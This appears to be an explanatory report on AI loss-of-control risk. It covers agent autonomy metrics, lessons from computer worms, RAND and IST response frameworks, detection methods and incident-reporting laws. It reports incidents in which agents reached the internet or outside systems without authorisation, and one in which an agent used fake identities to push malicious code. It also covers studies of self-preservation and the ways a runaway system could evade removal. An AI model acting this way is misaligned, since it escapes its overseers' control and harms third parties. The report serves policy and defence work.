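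Survival also takes judgement, which is harder to test and train than coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has much to do with evading engineers, but both lack an automatic check for success. An agent deciding whether a human helper will keep quiet would also lack one.

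However, an agent would not have to do difficult work all the time. Once it had a machine and a way to pay for it, it could do very little for weeks. Running for a month might then require only a few hard decisions, in which case the time horizon would overstate the difficulty of surviving.

### Agents in real jobs

Success rates in real jobs are much lower than METR's horizons might suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or a little less in OpenAI's own work, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure.

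The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers. A system with its own weights would have to run its model and notice when something went wrong. Running the model would probably be easier than the 25% figure suggests, because the system could use free, ready-made software instead of writing its own, as the agents in the self-copying tests did.

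*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to dispute popular forecasts that estimated new models' METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Because Naam compares real work with extrapolated horizons, the gap is better evidence against the forecasts than against METR's own measurements. It is still a good reason not to infer from a test score that a model could operate independently for months.

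In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A runaway system, however, would need to be good enough to keep its machines running, which could be easier or harder than satisfying an employer, depending on who was looking for it.

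The companies with the most capable agents still put people in charge of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The amount of agent activity per person is growing. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the 3.1 figure measures running time, not useful results. Running time still matters here because a person has to divide their attention among several agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. If a busy agent costs about $350 a day, as one did in an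 earlier business trial, that would pay for around 65 agents, and one unauthorised agent would barely change the bill.

### How the February 2026 judgement has aged

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. They reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. Leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

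The judgement was sensible at the time, but it should now be narrower. The best model in METR's January tests had a horizon of about five hours, and by November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. The July agents also shared notes, so limited working memory is a poor reason to think that agents can't carry on a long project.

But OpenAI supplied the July agents' computers throughout. No one has shown an agent surviving for months without an operator's support while people tried to remove it. That stronger kind of independence is much closer to what the threat requires, at least for economic self-sufficiency, though hosted self-sufficiency requires less.

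### What "weakly plausible" means

In their review, Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, but they rated autonomous replication, one of their eight properties, lower, as "speculative". These labels are ratings of the evidence, not of probability, so a "weakly plausible" outcome could have a 1% or a 60% chance of happening.

Three reviewers scored each of the 19 studies for three kinds of validity:

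- *Construct validity*: whether a test really measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model may recognise a test question because it has seen it before, without understanding its own situation.
- *Content validity*: whether the test covers the whole property. Installing a copy, for instance, is only part of autonomous replication.
- *External validity*: whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

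For each kind, the reviewers rated a study as reasonable, as needing caution or as insufficient. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most of the ratings called for caution, the result was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the study's evidence was for or against the property. A "highly plausible" result needed mostly "reasonable" ratings. Some studies covered several properties, so the reviewers reached 25 results in all. Only one was in a "highly" category, and it was evidence against models' awareness of their own situation.

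Autonomous replication is labelled "speculative" because the second Fudan study found evidence for the ability, *RepliBench* found evidence against it, and the rules treat an even split as speculative. The two studies tested different tasks, and both had reasonable construct validity. One more good study in favour might change the label to "weakly plausible".

The evidence on self-preservation is thinner than its "weakly plausible" label may suggest. It comes from two studies that put models in artificial crises. One tested 16 leading models in a setup where a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. In the other, models resisted changes to their values much less often when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. Self-preservation could explain these results, but so could a model playing the part that the scenario seemed to call for.

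Uuk and colleagues checked how much their conclusions depended on the scoring. With stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would be "speculative". With more generous scoring, strategic deception and agency (the ability to plan and act independently) would be "highly plausible", and autonomous replication would rise to "weakly plausible". The rating for situational awareness could change from implausible to plausible, so it deserves little weight.

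The review appeared in October 2026, but its cut-off was mid-2025, a year before the July incident. At the cut-off, models had time horizons of a few hours at most. Only a few months later, Bengio and colleagues had already noticed that models were telling tests apart from real use more often. Newer systems could well score differently on several properties.

Better studies may not settle everything. None of the 19 had high external validity, and Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a system can survive on the internet would be to release one. We would therefore expect weak evidence if the danger were small, but also if it were large and researchers were careful.

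### Whether organisations will hold agents back

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than progress in AI's abilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

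*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns. If that continues, a malfunctioning agent is unlikely to be running a power grid soon.

Stix and colleagues make the usual reply that competition steadily widens agents' permissions. Uuk and colleagues call the result *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competition and trust until they can no longer oversee those decisions properly. They left this route out of their review, but that is not evidence that it is unlikely.

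Anthropic's internal figures are evidence that people let agents work more independently as the agents improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The figures don't show that competition caused the change, since staff would probably have interrupted a better agent less often anyway.

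Regulators could try to stop the trend by requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic opposes such rules, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer, and that people mainly need to be able to see what an agent is doing and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it seems right about approvals, since someone who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day is unlikely to read each request. However, being able to step in helps little if an agent works overnight and nobody checks on it until morning.

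Both sides could be right about different organisations. Hospitals may take decades to give agents much freedom, while AI companies may do so within months. Agents at AI companies also have the most computing power and the easiest access to model weights. The threat could arise even if most organisations were careful. If 10,000 organisations ran capable agents and 99% of them kept strict limits, 100 would still be running agents without strict limits.

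Kapoor and colleagues don't think slow adoption is enough protection. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available and want several kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. Resilience would still help if an operator's limits on an agent failed.

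## Stopping a program that has got loose, from computer worms to AI

If the limits on an AI agent fail, someone has to find the agent and shut it down. Computer scientists have more than 40 years of experience with self-copying worms. Some worms have outlasted every attempt to remove them, though none had any intelligence. Plans for removing a runaway AI system are much newer and mostly untested.

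### The Xerox worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network. Many sat idle at night, so Shoch and Hupp wrote programs, called worms, that could spread to the idle machines and use them. Each worm had several parts, which ran on different machines and exchanged messages. If one part stopped responding, the others found an idle machine and loaded a new copy onto it.

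One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test this mechanism, and the next morning they found dozens of machines dead. Whenever someone restarted a machine, the worm loaded its program again. The program promptly crashed, leaving the worm missing a part, so it tried another machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. They couldn't tell which machines were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms.

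They had built in an emergency stop, a special message sent over the network. When they used it, every part of the worm shut down, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. They later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After the early tests, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month, until someone deliberately stopped them.

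This was a pure malfunction, and it didn't end by itself. The worm had no goal of surviving, but its makers had designed it to replace lost parts, and the fault left that ability intact. Operators of AI agents often want something similar, such as software that restarts an agent after a crash. That software could keep restarting a faulty agent even if the agent had no goal of surviving.

### The Morris worm

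On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to expose weak security and meant the worm to go unnoticed. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally left the computer alone if it reported one. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them always report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

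Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would try to infect the same machine. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reports that one machine at the University of Chicago recorded more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. At one extra copy for every seven attempts, it would have gained about 32 extra copies overnight. Morris had expected routine shutdowns to clear out the copies, but those happened only every week or two. Many machines slowed severely or crashed long before their next shutdown.

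About 60,000 computers were online at the time, and the worm affected fewer than 5% of them. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology captured copies of the worm during the first night. Berkeley published emergency measures within 12 hours and fixes for all the flaws the following evening. Most machines were back online by 8 November, although stray copies kept trying to infect other machines until early December.

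The worm also slowed efforts to stop it. A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they took well over 24 hours to get through the overloaded network. Some sites disconnected themselves for protection, which kept the repairs from reaching them. Experts who met afterwards concluded that the worm was stopped quickly almost entirely because programmers already knew one another. Within weeks, the US military's research agency set up a permanent emergency team to coordinate responses to future incidents.

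### Worms that outlast their operators

Conficker, a worm made by criminals, appeared in November 2008. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Senki's *Conficker Working Group* puts the number of infected systems at over seven million in October 2009, and Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives a figure of up to nine million.

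Machines infected with the Conficker worm checked 250 new internet addresses a day for instructions, and the criminals behind it needed to register only one of them. In early 2009, security companies, researchers and internet registries formed a group to register or block every address first. The group mostly succeeded, but two small mistakes in March let the criminals update some of the machines. The criminals then used Conficker to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people, but eventually lost control of the network and abandoned it.

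Cutting the criminals off from the infected machines didn't remove the worm. Conficker kept spreading until around the end of 2010, when it had probably run out of vulnerable computers. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group began its work. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year after the peak. At that rate, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall below 1,000.

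Conficker switched off Windows updates and blocked security websites, which made it harder to remove. There was also little pressure to remove it, perhaps because internet providers considered an abandoned worm harmless. Several countries had set up centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Leaving the machines infected was risky, because a computer open to one worm is often open to others. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in records of Conficker infections.

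Mozi, a worm that infects routers and other cheap connected devices, has survived a direct attempt to shut it down. In late 2023, someone, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed the worm from infected devices. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. They saw no new versions or instructions, so probably nobody is running it.

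Half of the Mozi worm's infections last less than about ten hours. The worm survives because it infects vulnerable devices about as fast as it disappears from others. Removing copies therefore achieves little unless people also fix or replace the devices. The network may have a weak point, though. 83 devices, or 0.02% of the total, stayed active throughout the study, and 71% of the other devices had at least one of them in their contact lists.

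### How an AI system would differ

These cases show that a program can persist without intelligence, as long as it has a way to copy itself and a supply of machines that nobody looks after. An AI system could therefore be hard to remove even if it planned poorly and had no goal of surviving.

But worms were tiny compared with AI models. The part of Morris's worm that first entered a new machine was 99 lines of code, whereas even a small language model usually takes up a gigabyte or more. A worm could run on almost any vulnerable computer, often without the owner noticing. People noticed Morris's worm within hours because it overloaded their machines, while Conficker lasted for years partly because it usually didn't overload them. A capable AI model would put a heavy load on most computers, so in this respect it would be more like Morris's worm.

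The old worms also couldn't adapt or plan. Morris's worm couldn't find new flaws once programmers had fixed the ones it relied on. Conficker improved only when its operators updated it, and Mozi still uses flaws from 2022 or earlier. An AI system would probably be easier to notice than Conficker. But it would probably be harder to outwit, because it could look for new flaws, move before a hosting company closed its account, or mislead the people searching for it.

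### RAND's work on emergency response

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines how prepared governments and companies are. It finds no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. AI companies' safety frameworks also have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

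Detection depends mostly on tests before release and AI companies' own monitoring, with little outside checking. People can modify and run open models with hardly any oversight. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

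They want governments to agree on a definition, track computing power, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. They also want AI companies to prepare fast containment measures and practise using them. The Xerox experiments support the advice to prepare. The emergency stop worked only because Shoch and Hupp had built it into the worm beforehand. Nobody can add a reliable stop to copies of an open model that are already on other people's computers.

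Responders also need to know whose system they are dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion in July 2026, it did not know that the agents were OpenAI's.

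### Drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers a much worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three measures that a country could, at least in principle, take quickly and on its own. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about the paper, lists them in roughly ascending order of the collateral damage they might cause.

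The least destructive option is to use another AI system against the rogue one. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", self-modifying programs that would spread through the digital world. The update that removed Mozi from many devices was a much simpler tool of this kind, but thousands of devices are still infected. Self-modifying programs could also malfunction, leaving people with two runaway systems to remove.

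Another option is to shut down large parts of the internet. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua reports that this may be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and alternative routes. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, communications and much of the economy. Copies of the AI could keep running on machines that still had power. The people hunting them would lose an important way to coordinate and share repairs, as some sites did in 1988.

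Disconnecting part of a network can make a program multiply. When a break in the network split a Xerox worm in two, each part lost contact with the other and started a replacement. When the connection came back, there were two worms. A system designed to replace missing copies could behave the same way on a much larger scale.

The most extreme option is to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a huge area. The United States produced a powerful pulse in 1962 when it exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. Using a pulse against an AI system could also knock out power for homes and hospitals, and another country might mistake the explosion for an attack. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND found none of the three options reliable and warned that they could trigger nuclear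 retaliation.

A government would probably choose the last two options only if it was already convinced that the AI system would do more damage than they would. By then, the system might have had plenty of time to spread. This is a good reason to put more effort into finding a runaway system while one company or a few hosting providers can still stop it.

### Warning levels

Intelligence agencies watch for signs of an approaching attack and raise the alert level as the signs accumulate. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They look for seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour.

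| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with none of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
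| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, attempts at correction failing, and large-scale harm |

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had already tested how people might respond to such an emergency. In two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025, participants talked through an imagined case of urgent loss of control at a leading AI company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a serious gap in people's knowledge of what loss of control could mean. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

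That analysis, published in August 2026, rates the summer's incidents at Level 2. They include the Hugging Face intrusion and three cases that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems.

IST was most worried by a case from the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

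The rating is open to question. IST itself identifies three of its seven behaviours in the British case: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. Three behaviours in a single case is one of the signs of Level 4, so the case belongs there if any one sign is enough, but not if all of them are required. The scale would be more useful in an emergency if it specified how many signs are needed and what a company or government must do at each level.

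Except for Level 5, the levels also indicate little about how easily people could stop a system. A deceptive agent that its operator can switch off in a minute could rate higher than a simple faulty program with thousands of untraceable copies. Because the threat depends on how hard a system is to remove, it would help to rate that separately from its level.

In all of the summer's incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Companies can check for these conditions before a test starts, without having to work out what an agent might be planning.

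### Searching public data

An AI system that has left its developer's network may not appear in the developer's records. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose looking for it with *open-source intelligence*, or investigation using publicly available information. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace that a system outside human control might leave.

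Investigators would concentrate on three methods. They could collect conversations that users have posted online and look for deception or other worrying behaviour. They could compare public records of internet addresses and hosting to find unexpected connections or copies. They could also compare what an agent tells its operators with what it actually does. Other clues include an agent doing far more than its task requires, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

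Bollinger and colleagues consider it highly feasible to collect users' reports. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copying as low unless regulators give investigators access to private data. However, copying is one of the most important things to detect in a system that has got loose.

The most promising place to look for a loose AI system may be the companies that run models for others. Advanced agents do most of their reasoning through a few large cloud providers, which could notice strange patterns of use. Looking for these patterns would work much better with the providers' help, because they see far more of this traffic than the public does. It wouldn't catch a system running its own model on local hardware, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that agents leave fewer traces visible to outsiders as they move from the cloud to local machines.

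False alarms would be another problem. Suppose ten out of a million agents are running without permission. A detector that catches 90% of those ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find nine runaway agents and flag about 1,000 authorized ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but real runaway systems would presumably also be rare. Each alarm would need a second check, perhaps against billing records, before anyone cut off a customer.

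Bollinger and colleagues don't think public data on its own can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case. They expect the data to be useful mainly for spotting anomalies and making the case for access to private records. They also think the more immediate danger is an agent with a legitimate job that gradually exceeds its role while its operators stop checking. Such an agent would be easier to locate than an escaped one, though its operators might be less willing to stop it.

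### What would make removal harder or easier

The chance of finding every copy of a program falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and the chances are independent, they will find all of ten copies about 90% of the time, all of 100 copies about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 almost never. A single missed copy could start the spread again if it can still copy itself.

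Open weights make a system harder to eliminate. Even if every unauthorised copy were deleted, anyone could download the original model and run it again, along with any fault in its weights.

Removing a system from several countries would be at least as hard as removing it from the one with the least effective response. Infections by the Conficker worm fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. After ten years at those rates, about 7% of the infections would remain in a slow country and 0.1% or less in a fast one. An AI system that can choose where to run could favour countries where companies respond slowly or don't cooperate with foreign investigators.

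The hardest obstacle to stopping a program may be that people rely on it. Nobody at Xerox needed the worm, so Shoch and Hupp could stop it at once. A hospital that depended on a faulty AI system to schedule operations would need a replacement before shutting it down. The hospital could make removal much easier by keeping a simpler system ready and regularly practising the switch.

A large AI model, however, is easier to find, because the owner of the specialised chips it needs has a strong financial reason to notice if they are busy with someone else's work. This is much less true of small models.

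Investigators can also look for a system that rents computers by following its monthly payments or comparing billing records from different companies. A system that uses stolen computing power makes no such payments.

### Duties to report

Other companies can look for a runaway system only if they know about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but not in tests designed to provoke such deception.

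The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, within five days. A report could therefore be due before anyone gets hurt, which makes the European rules more useful as an early warning.

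A US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, its definition includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instructions or operating beyond its intended scope. A reporting duty based on that definition could overwhelm officials with reports of minor faults, while California's could miss a system that has escaped but not yet injured anyone. It might be better to require a report when a system is still running after its operator has tried to stop it, or when the operator can't account for all its copies.

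The Californian and European reporting deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days before the company stopped them, and for most of that time it didn't know there was anything to report.
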